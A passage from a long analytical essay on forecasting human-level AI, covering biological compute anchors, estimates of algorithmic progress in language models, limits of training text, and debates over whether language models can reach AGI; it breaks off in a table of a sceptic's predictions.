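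The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP in total. Cotra then multiplies by about 1,000, partly because AI systems learn inefficiently. GPT-3 read the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of text, and AlphaStar played for 10,000 lifetimes. This adjustment makes sense for a descendant of those systems, but little sense for an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person does. Someone forecasting brain-like AGI should therefore start from 10^24 and justify any increase separately.

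### A requirement that depends entirely on language models

In 2023 Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, which replaces biology with the scaling law for text. The gap between a language model's loss and the lowest achievable loss measures how far its writing differs statistically from human writing. The smaller the gap, the more text a judge has to read to tell the two apart. For an ideal judge who starts undecided and wants odds of nine to one,

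tokens needed ≈ ln(9) / gap ≈ 2.2 / gap

where the gap is in natural-log units per token. A gap of 0.01 gives the model away after about 220 tokens. At 0.0001, the judge needs 22,000 tokens, about as long as a long scientific paper. A model that could write papers indistinguishable from those of human scientists could presumably do the thinking behind them, so the compute needed for that gap is a rough upper limit on the requirement. (Human judges are less perceptive than the ideal one, which lowers it.) If the gap halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, a plausible rate for illustration, going from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes about 13 factors of ten.

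This estimate wouldn't apply if AI moved to a paradigm that doesn't predict text, because the estimate is based on the gap between a model's writing and a human's. The approach has problems even with current language models, because reinforcement learning makes them better at tasks without making their writing more like the average human's.

### The price of a lifetime of computation

For the lifetime anchor, a commenter on Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that a human lifetime takes roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 five years later. That drop is in line with the long-run improvement in chips, since compute per dollar that grows 1.5-fold a year grows 7.6-fold in five years.

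Large training runs passed this level long ago. Training GPT-3 used about one lifetime of computation by this measure. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, or roughly 70 and 1,700 lifetimes.

If training human-level AI takes only as much compute as a human brain uses in one lifetime, cheaper chips matter only because they let more people look for the missing algorithm. A group with $3 million could afford 15 full-scale attempts in 2025 and 100 in 2030. Raising the estimate a thousandfold, as Cotra does, barely changes this conclusion, because 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $200 million in 2025 and is less than Grok 4 used.

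Cotra considered the lifetime anchor unlikely. Companies could already afford that much computation in 2020, and she argued that they would have built transformative AI if it were enough. She therefore cut low values from all her estimates, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability. Her argument is now stronger for familiar kinds of neural networks, because developers have since trained many of them with far more compute. It is much weaker for an undiscovered algorithm. Nobody has run one at any scale, so the absence of AGI doesn't show that it would need more than a lifetime's worth of computation.

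If the anchor is wrong, the range of possible compute requirements is enormous. At the commenter's 2025 price, evolution's 10^41 FLOP would cost hundreds of millions of years of world economic output. Another commenter asks why the requirement should be near the compute of one lifetime rather than closer, on a logarithmic scale, to that of evolution. The first replies that both deserve some weight, but evolution deserves less because it was so inefficient.

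### Byrnes's estimate of a single gaming chip

Byrnes explains his much lower number in a separate post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He thinks there is a 75% chance that one gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 chip, could run at human speed an AGI as good at science as John von Neumann.

He treats the brain as an upper limit on the computing power human-level AI needs. It has about 10^14 synapses, and between 10^13 and 10^14 signals pass through them each second. He counts one operation per signal, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP per second. An RTX 4090 graphics card performs 8.3 × 10^13. He suspects the true requirement is perhaps 100 times lower, but supports that figure only with an analogy. Simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator while it multiplies two numbers takes far more work than multiplying them directly on a laptop,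 and copying the brain neuron by neuron might be similarly wasteful.

His estimate of the brain's memory relies on language models. He guesses that a compressed GPT-3 holds about 100 times as much linguistic and factual knowledge as a person, and that about a tenth of the cortex stores such knowledge. If so, the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes, which the chip could read through 100 times a second.

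Critics mostly attack the memory argument. One commenter objects that it assumes, without proving, that a 2022 language model already stores everything human-level language requires. Another argues that the RTX 4090 reaches its advertised speed only on dense blocks of numbers, while the brain's connections are sparse. This commenter says a faithful brain model would have to fetch about 10^14 bytes per second, a hundred times what the chip can manage. Byrnes also reports an estimate by Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and AI, that training would take about 1,000 such chips because of memory. Byrnes replies that GPT-3 seems to do about ten times as much thinking per operation as the brain's language areas, so the brain's sprawling layout can't be saving much computation.

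In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit on the memory an AGI would need to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised thousands of books. He says the change makes little difference to his view. But the RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so an AGI near the new limit would not fit on it without further tricks.

Estimates of computing power affect timelines most through training. Byrnes puts the ratio of training computation to one year's running computation at about 20, based on a person who becomes a competent engineer by age 20. Holden Karnofsky, extrapolating from language models, puts it at several hundred million. For an AI that runs at 10^14 FLOP per second, Byrnes's ratio implies about 6 × 10^22 FLOP for training, which is less than GPT-3 used, while Karnofsky's implies around 10^30, about 2,000 times what Grok 4 used.

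One RTX 4090 would take about 24 years to perform even 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If Byrnes's hundredfold saving is real, the time falls to about three months. Otherwise the developer has to split the work among many chips, which may not be possible for an algorithm that learns from experiences one at a time. The post *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* cautiously assumes that the brain's way of learning can't combine experiences gained in parallel. A commenter replies that biology isn't evidence either way, because animals could never split up and merge again even if the algorithm allowed it.

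Byrnes's estimate is for AGI that researchers have been refining for three years after the method became widely known. When AGI arrives depends on the first version, which could be far less efficient. His main doubt about the estimate is that researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain a lot of computation, and make up for it with scale.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies to it

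In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that biological anchors can't date AGI. He reasoned that the brain's computation shows how much one design uses, but AI researchers will use other designs, whose computing needs aren't tied to the brain's. He also mocked the idea that forecasters now know which method will lead to AGI, since forecasters a decade earlier could have been just as sure of the methods of their day. Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes him as saying he wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually find a way to run AGI on a home computer from 1995, perhaps after a hundred or a thousand years.

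Cotra's defenders reply that her argument never required today's deep learning to be the final method, and her report supports them. She estimates the computation needed with 2020 methods and expects that amount to fall as algorithms improve, possibly below 10^23 FLOP. She also counts an anchor as correct if any successful training run uses about as much computation as the anchor predicts, whatever the technique. A forecast based on a method that would eventually work can still serve as a latest date, since a better method could only bring the date forward.

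These replies answer Yudkowsky only if algorithms improve gradually, because a steady yearly factor can then describe the change. If a new algorithm cut the requirement a thousandfold in one year, Cotra's method could account for the drop only after it had happened. People who copy the brain's algorithm would probably need roughly as much computing power as the brain uses, so the anchors remain useful for judging whether hardware would limit them.

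### How Cotra's inputs have fared

In 2026, Alexander returned to the report in an essay, which also appeared as the Astral Codex Ten Podcast episode *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He credits Cotra with getting the importance of scale right, predicting the AI boom and introducing the idea of time horizons.

Cotra's estimate failed on algorithmic progress. She had only one study to rely on, in which OpenAI found a 44-fold gain in image classifiers over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year, and she rounded that rate down. Genewein and colleagues put the rate for recent AI at threefold a year. Over five years, OpenAI's rate gives a 15-fold gain, while Genewein and colleagues' rate gives a 243-fold gain.

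That difference is enough to move her forecast by many years. With a 243-fold gain, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 equals about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. The table keeps Cotra's requirements and extends effective compute from that point, first at the tenfold yearly growth used earlier, then at the 4.5-fold yearly growth that chips and algorithms would provide if spending stayed flat.

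| Anchor | Date with tenfold growth | Date with spending frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, adjusted | already passed | already passed |
| Short horizon | 2027 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2029 | 2032 |
| Medium horizon | 2030 | 2033 |
| Long horizon | 2034 | 2039 |
| Evolution | 2037 | 2043 |

The medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra thought most likely, now gives a date in the early 2030s, compared with her original overall median of 2050, even though her biological inputs haven't changed. The later rows deserve much less trust than the earlier ones. Reaching the long-horizon anchor by 2034 would mean spending about 1,200 times as much on a training run as in 2025. The 2043 date for evolution needs no extra spending, but it assumes that algorithms improve threefold every year from 2020 onwards, for a total gain of about 120 billion-fold.

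## Separating general algorithmic progress from progress specific to language models

The threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, which brought Cotra's dates forward by many years, was measured in language models. Some of that gain would help any kind of AI. The rest exists only because developers train ever larger networks to predict text, and nobody has grounds for applying it to a different learning algorithm.

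### How researchers measure a better algorithm

If one method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a later method needs 10^21, the later method has a compute-equivalent gain of ten.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated this gain from over 200 evaluations of models released between 2012 and 2023. They used scores for predicting Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token counts for more as time passes:

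L = E + A/(N·e^(gt))^α + B/(D·e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a base year, and g and h are the growth rates of efficiency in using parameters and data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln(2)/(g + h) years. Their best estimate of this halving time is eight months, the figure Shah and colleagues use. That is a 2.8-fold gain a year, which most forecasters round to three.

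In the version published at NeurIPS, Ho and colleagues give a wide 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the time algorithmic efficiency takes to double, which means anything from a 64-fold to a 1.5-fold gain each year.

Extending the central rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warn that this is an extrapolation, and that no newer model in their data matches an older one with even 10,000 times less compute. They also expected some inventions to help large models much more than small ones, a difference their preferred formula can't represent.

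### Why later estimates are so much higher

Epoch AI collects later estimates of algorithmic progress in its Gradient Updates newsletter. A 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues estimates 6-fold progress a year with its main method and 20-fold with ordinary regression. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate 3-fold. The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

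| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, ordinary regression | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| MIRI, median across ability levels | 16 | |
| MIRI, weighted average across ability levels | 60 | |
| Epoch AI's newsletter, best guess including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

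The 2024 paper measures text prediction and covers only pretraining. The newer estimates use benchmark scores, so they include some of the gains from reinforcement learning and from training data chosen to suit the tests.

MIRI also measures what it calls catch-up progress. For each level of ability on a benchmark index, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with the least training compute so far, using releases from 2023 to 2025. Many models that use little training compute reach a level quickly because their developers train them on the output of a larger model, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The measure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, and distillation doesn't help anyone build the first model at a new level. A forecaster who put MIRI's figure of 60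 into the toy forecast, where AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, would get 15 months instead of about three years. But that figure describes progress in matching abilities that earlier models already had, and AGI would require a model with new ones.

Sparse data widens the spread of estimates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models implies a gain of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, in a year. The estimates are also biased because the developers with the best methods tend to have the most compute, and a regression has trouble separating the two effects. Whitfill argued that correcting for this could make growth as much as nine times slower than the 2024 figure. The newsletter's author, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, calls that potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

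### An attempt to account for the 22,000-fold gain

If algorithms really improved 22,000-fold, someone should be able to list the inventions responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to do so. (They treat the gain as covering 2012 to 2023, although Ho and colleagues counted it from 2014.)

The first experiments were ablations, in which the researchers swapped one modern component of a network for its predecessor and measured how much more compute the network then needed. On a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a newer activation function reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44, and a change in how the network normalises its internal signals by 1.87. Newer learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference.

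The gains also overlapped. If four of the changes had contributed independently, their gains would have multiplied to 3.43, but reversing all four made a transformer only 1.33 times less efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in the Model T. Replacing an LSTM, the recurrent network that dominated before 2017, with a fully modern transformer gave a total efficiency gain of 6.28 times in the main experiments and 7.9 times in an appendix.

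For inventions they couldn't test, the researchers surveyed other papers. They found that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, improved training efficiency by a factor of about 2 at most. Splitting text into tokens poorly can raise training costs by 68%. They estimated that all the inventions outside their ablations together improved efficiency less than tenfold, which brings the total gain, including the inventions they tested, to less than 100-fold.

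That left a factor of more than 200 unexplained, so they tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 6.28 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a loss of 4.4, which takes a larger training run, it needed 26 times as much. The modern transformer and a 2017-style one improved with compute at almost the same rate.

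Gundlach and colleagues found one other improvement that depends strongly on scale, this time by calculation. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text that favoured model size too heavily. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected it in 2022. The original rule wastes little compute at 10^20 FLOP but nearly nine tenths of it at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the frontier in 2025.

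| Change between 2017 and 2025 | Gain at 2 × 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 846 |
| Better division between model size and text | nearly 10 |
| Everything else they counted | about 2.5 |
| Total | 21,400 |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 91% of this total. For 2012 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 6,930-fold gain, 89% of which (again on a logarithmic scale) comes from scale-dependent changes. They suggest that the remaining unexplained factor of about 3 could come from better data or many small inventions. The version they presented at ICML 2026 keeps the 6,930 figure.

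### How one invention can look like steady progress

The fitted curves from these experiments show how the effect arises. With 1.9 as the loss that no amount of training removes, and C as the training compute,

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Setting the losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with compute C. Dividing that by C gives the transformer's advantage, which is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4.

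Suppose a developer switches to transformers at 10^18 FLOP, then never improves the algorithm again but raises training compute 4.2-fold a year, the historical rate Gundlach and colleagues use.

| Years after the switch | Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^18 | 9 × 10^19 | 91 |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 4.9 × 10^21 | 277 |
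| 4 | 3.1 × 10^20 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 845 |
| 6 | 5.5 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2,570 |
| 8 | 9.7 × 10^22 | 7.6 × 10^26 | 7,840 |

Comparing each year's model with an LSTM suggests that algorithms improve by 75% a year, which is a doubling every 15 months, while comparing it with the first transformer suggests no improvement. In their version of this calculation, Gundlach and colleagues get about 63% a year against the LSTM and zero against the transformer.

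The bottom rows depend on a long extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the last row extends the LSTM fit by about ten orders of magnitude, and small errors in the slopes matter a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, their total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. The central value in that analysis was 3,360, lower than their headline figure. They also found little published work on how to scale an LSTM well, and better settings might narrow the gap.

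The evidence for scale dependence is stronger than the evidence for any particular total. The gap between the two networks widened fourfold within the range the researchers tested. Ho and colleagues' data are also consistent with scale dependence. Formulas in which the slopes change over time fit the data almost as well as steady exponential progress does, so the data can't show which description is right.

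### What scale dependence does to a forecast

Most forecasts multiply growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency, as if the two were independent. If much of the efficiency gain comes from using old inventions at larger scale, a slowdown in spending slows growth in both.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, calculates that the 21,400-fold efficiency gain since 2017 shrinks to 155-fold if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency then doubles every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of the remaining gain comes from the switch to transformers.

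The toy forecast shows the effect on dates. Genewein and colleagues' figures have compute growing 3.75-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold. If the algorithmic gain contains a part proportional to C^0.39, that part contributes 1.67-fold a year and all other inventions contribute 1.8-fold. Now suppose investors stop increasing their spending, so that compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, at 1.5-fold a year. The algorithmic gain falls from 3 to 2.1. Reaching 1,000 times today's effective compute takes 6 years, compared with 4.6 years for a forecaster who keeps the gain at 3. (*AI that automates research faces the same limit if its computing power is fixed*, a constraint that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) builds into its model of an intelligence explosion.)

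Scale dependence also makes a sudden jump more plausible. Suppose someone finds a successor to the transformer whose curve is steeper by the same ratio and which matches the transformer's efficiency at 10^21 FLOP. At 10^26 FLOP it would be 87 times as efficient, which would shorten the toy forecast by almost two years. In small experiments below that crossover, it would look worse than a transformer, so a laboratory might well discard it. An average of past yearly gains does not help predict such a discovery, because one event of this kind accounts for most of the average.

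Forethought adds that such inventions get easier to notice as experiments get larger. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin. Mixture-of-experts may be another example. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a fixed 2-fold gain, but Forethought cites two later papers, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. These estimates differ widely, but both papers find that the gain grows with scale.

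### How much progress a different learning algorithm would inherit

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses Gundlach and colleagues' results to argue that the usual exponential figures combine several different things. He guesses that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He says the rest of what people call algorithmic progress is mostly longer context windows, better use of particular chips, better training data, and new kinds of training such as reinforcement learning.

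Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a roughly 600-fold reduction. He suggests one way to divide that reduction into parts. The last column shows how much of each part would carry over to a brain-like system that learned without a large body of text.

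| Source of the saving | Byrnes's rough factor | Would brain-like AGI inherit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | Yes, if it runs on the same chips |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 | Mostly not |
| Fitting the software to the hardware | 2.5 | In part |
| Better training data | 8 | No |

Such a system would get a 6-fold to 15-fold saving, out of a total of 600-fold. Nearly all of that smaller saving comes from hardware, which a forecast should count separately. Byrnes offers the factors only as a plausible split, and he says he wrote the post quickly and has no experience training LLMs. The conclusion holds even if the factors are imprecise, because most of the software gain would not carry over under any similar split.

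Byrnes also suspects that some company figures count the same gain twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in early 2025 that algorithms improve about fourfold a year. Byrnes imagines a company whose chips do useful work 60% of the time. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and useful work drops to 40% of the time until engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers can fairly claim a 1.5-fold gain. But an outside forecaster who has already assumed that the new chips do useful work 60% of the time would count that gain twice by multiplying by 1.5.

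Reinforcement learning and other tuning reduce the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score, which is a good reason not to set them aside. Byrnes calls them important but doesn't think efficiency can measure them. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute, and another that a single post-training technique is usually worth a 5-fold to 30-fold increase. A forecast of when language models will automate research should include these gains. Readers' comments led Byrnes to raise his guess for the core algorithm, which was 3-fold to 5-fold in an earlier version.

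The objection matters less for another kind of AI. Reinforcement learning is much older than language models and would remain available. But the way developers now apply it requires a model that already succeeds at some attempts, because the training works by reinforcing successes. Language models get that initial ability from pretraining on text.

A new learning algorithm could still improve fast once people worked on it, but Ho and colleagues' review of other fields shows that rates of improvement vary widely. In image recognition, one statistical study found that the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 9 months. For systems that learn games and simulated physical tasks, the amount of practice needed halved every 5 to 18 months. Software for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, became only 9 times faster between about 2001 and 2020, doubling in speed every six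 years. A survey of more than 100 families of algorithms found that many had stagnated while others improved enormously. This record supports a wide range of possible rates for a new algorithm, starting from whatever efficiency its first working version has.

### Why rival architectures end up level with transformers

None of the newer architectures described earlier has clearly pulled away from the transformer, and their curves run roughly parallel to its curve.

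Perhaps the training text, more than the network's design, determines how steeply loss falls. Much of the theory that Gundlach and colleagues review treats the structure of the training data as the main influence, and several older experiments found the same slope for different networks. The three fits by Gundlach and colleagues all gave a minimum loss near 1.9, as expected if the minimum depends on the text. If this explanation is right, parity doesn't count against language models, because any competent design would learn about as much from the same text. Progress would then come from more compute and better data.

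Alternatively, the whole approach might be limited, because all the competing architectures learn by predicting human text. Someone who believes this would also expect them to perform about equally, but would attribute the limit to the training objective rather than the architecture.

The comparisons made so far can't distinguish between these explanations, because every network in them predicts text. They do rule out the simplest version of the first, in which architecture doesn't affect the slope, because the LSTM and the transformer learned from the same text and scaled differently. The old LSTM seems to have had a fixable weakness, since its descendant xLSTM caught up with the transformer, as expected if text allowed a certain maximum slope and good designs approached it. That is a guess from very few cases, and the comparison also favours the transformer, because researchers took years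 to learn how to scale it properly and nobody has put comparable effort into its rivals.

### The limited supply of human text

Sarma and colleagues cite a window of 2026 to 2032 for when high-quality public text will run out. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, which Gundlach and colleagues reproduce, the amount of text a developer wants roughly doubles each year if compute grows 3.75-fold each year. Demand would therefore grow about 64-fold over that window, so its width reflects a great deal of uncertainty about the supply.

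The same law gives an idea of how hard the shortage would bite. It has the form

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

When a developer divides compute optimally between model size and data, the loss term for model size is 82% as large as the term for data (0.28 divided by 0.34), or 45% of the loss that training could still remove. Once the text runs out, the amount of data, D, is fixed, and a larger model can reduce only that 45%. Even an infinitely large model, which would need unlimited compute, would gain no more than a 50-fold increase in compute would have brought with plentiful text. That is about three years of normal growth at 3.75-fold a year.

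Developers can loosen this limit by having models write new training text, and they already spend billions of dollars a year on data from experts and on practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The supply of usable text may also be larger than estimates of high-quality text suggest. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that removing poor text helps at small scale but does harm once compute is large enough.

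Recent progress suggests that these substitutes work, at least for now. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, most likely because of better data. Forecasters should therefore treat the text shortage as a possible cause of a slowdown in pretraining.

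## Judging whether language models can reach human-level AI

A shortage of text would delay AGI if LLMs are the route to it. Forecasters also have to judge whether LLMs can lead to AGI at all, and the answer may be different for automating AI research or reaching ASI.

### Which milestone language models have to reach

AI research happens on computers, and a program can score much of the work. AGI would also have to do jobs that people learn over years from colleagues and customers, and little of that knowledge is written down. ASI would have to go far beyond anything in human writing. LLMs might therefore automate AI research without ever becoming ASI, because the automated researchers could invent a different kind of AI that becomes ASI first.

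Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who wrote about the returns to further scaling in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), gave separate probabilities for AGI and ASI in a comment on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1*. If AGI arrives before 2035, he thinks there is about a 65% chance that LLMs were the key paradigm, and he finds it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%. He counts full automation of AI research as AGI here, and he includes LLMs trained further with reinforcement learning. His guess for ASI built basically by scaling LLMs is about 30%. He says he hasn't thought these views through very carefully.

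The 65% estimate applies only if AGI arrives before 2035. A forecaster who sees a 50% chance of AGI by then should put the chance of LLM-based AGI before 2035 at about 33%. Another commenter would move the cutoff to 2030 or 2032, when growth in compute has to slow and training text runs short. If LLMs haven't automated AI research by then, this commenter would conclude that automating it probably requires a new paradigm.

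Thane Ruthenis is much more sceptical. His *A Bear Case* (2025) predicts that no known way of improving LLMs will lead to AGI. A comment under the post, apparently his own, gives a 20% chance that someone will still manage to build an LLM-based system capable of taking off.

### Whether imitation sets a ceiling

Byrnes set out his main argument early in 2026 on Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*. He thinks LLMs get most of their ability from imitation, because they predict what a person would write next and output that prediction. Imitation works for many useful tasks because the training data contain something similar. New Olympiad mathematics problems, for example, resemble tens of thousands of published problems with solutions. Byrnes expects LLMs to struggle more as tasks become less like anything people have already written.

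He used to say that LLMs would plateau, but now thinks "plateau" was the wrong word, because LLMs may keep improving, as chess engines do at chess, while remaining weaker than people in some respects. He points out that humans invented language, science and the world economy with no outside source of training data. He doubts that millions of LLMs, sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years, could build up new knowledge in the same way.

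The usual reply is that reinforcement learning doesn't depend on imitation, because it strengthens whatever earns a good score, including methods nobody has written down. For example, Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can score a proof of a theorem no human has proved.

Mathematics in 2026 gives this reply a lot of support:

- OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks.
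- A research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture from 2008 about quantum computing by its third day of work, according to Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*.
- Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196* (2026). Anthropic has since cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

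These reports warrant some caution. Lean can confirm that a proof follows from its starting statements, but people still have to check that those statements express the intended theorem, and human checking lags behind. According to a November headline in Linford's newsletter, no mathematician had checked a proof Anthropic posted.

Outside mathematics, experiments can score a model's work. According to Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, OpenAI reports that of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2, 35 (11%) attached to their targets in the laboratory. That rate is hard to judge without knowing how other design methods do on the same targets.

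If even some of the proofs are correct, LLMs are not limited to existing human knowledge in mathematics. Byrnes's argument is still plausible for work that is hard to score, such as choosing a research direction or running a company. The argument matters more for AGI and ASI than for the parts of AI research with a clear measure of success.

### Whether a frozen model can learn on the job

Since an LLM's parameters stay fixed after training, anything it learns on the job has to fit into its context window (the text it can take in at once) or into notes it can reread. Byrnes thinks an LLM might invent a new mathematical concept, but he doubts it could then spend months exploring that concept and building others on it while keeping all the new knowledge in its context window. He sees the same kind of learning in ordinary jobs, such as when someone who packs groceries every day gradually gets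 a feel for what goes where.

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claims about what LLMs can't do, because developers have overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. He takes continual learning and data efficiency more seriously, and wouldn't be surprised if progress so far covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level. But he also thinks developers might close either gap within a few years, or manage without closing it. Very long contexts with large file systems, regular parameter updates and quickly built practice tasks might together substitute for continual learning.

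The disagreement is partly about how hard it is to teach an AI something new. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes uses the example of running a restaurant. An LLM developer might collect emails and files from successful restaurants, or build a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. A human owner learns by doing the job instead. One commenter replies that the difference hardly matters if AI can do the collecting and training itself. Byrnes answers that this work is often slow or expensive, and impossible where the data don't exist.

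Tests from 2026 give mixed results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Epoch AI researchers let three leading models keep notes on what they learned from playing a complex board game. The models had not improved after 30 attempts.

GPT-6 Astra did much better in September on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. Its score depended heavily on the harness, the program that connects the model to the test and manages its memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled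 our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect from the same kind of change with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Part of what looks like an inability to learn comes from poor handling of short-term memory, which developers can fix without a new paradigm. But a model that masters a game by handling short-term memory better has not changed its parameters, so it will start the next job with the same skills as before. Mowshowitz's *AI #193* (2026) says Astra can usefully edit the parameters of LLMs, which might become a more direct way to store new skills permanently. To show that this works, a model would still have to keep improving at a job over months without forgetting what it already knew.

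### Whether the need for so much data matters

LLMs need far more data than people do. Cotra's comparison for GPT-3 implies roughly 3 billion tokens per human lifetime, so the 36 trillion tokens used to train a recent model equal about 12,000 lifetimes of data.

Inefficient learning may not matter much for widely shared skills, because a developer pays for the data once and can then run any number of copies. Kokotajlo suggests that learning from the whole fleet of deployed agents might make up for the inefficiency. If a job takes a person one year to learn and an AI needs 10,000 times as much experience, a fleet of 100,000 agents doing that job would gather the experience in about five weeks.

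The calculation assumes that all the agents do the same job, that somebody can tell which attempts succeeded, and that the company may train on its customers' work. A new scientific field would not meet the first condition, since it might produce only a few dozen experiments a year. Poor data efficiency is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that LLMs can pioneer new fields than to doubt that they can replace large numbers of workers who do similar things.

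### Whether text can teach a model about the physical world

In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports Yann LeCun's view that LLMs are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, because they handle sequences of symbols well but do not understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. LeCun left Meta after 12 years to found AMI, which builds world models and has a reported $1 billion in initial funding.

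LeCun often makes the point by counting bytes. Nearly all the useful public text comes to about 30 trillion tokens, or about 10^14 bytes at roughly three bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes through vision alone.

The comparison shows that video contains a huge amount of data, but not that intelligence requires video. Each moment of vision mostly repeats the one before, so the child receives much less new information than the byte count suggests. People who are blind from birth grow up with normal intelligence. Developers can also train an LLM on images and video, and the result still counts as an LLM if text prediction remains at its core.

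There is some evidence that LLMs can build models of an environment. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. Simple games are very different from kitchens and building sites, though, and LeCun could be right about robots. If so, he would also be right about most physical jobs, but those jobs matter little for automating AI research and fall outside a definition of AGI that covers only cognitive work.

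### How the sceptics' predictions have turned out

*A Bear Case* is useful because Ruthenis committed himself to specific predictions in early 2025.

| Prediction | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, will probably fall by the end of 2025, but might hold out for years | Astra reached 98% on the hardest tier in September 2026 |
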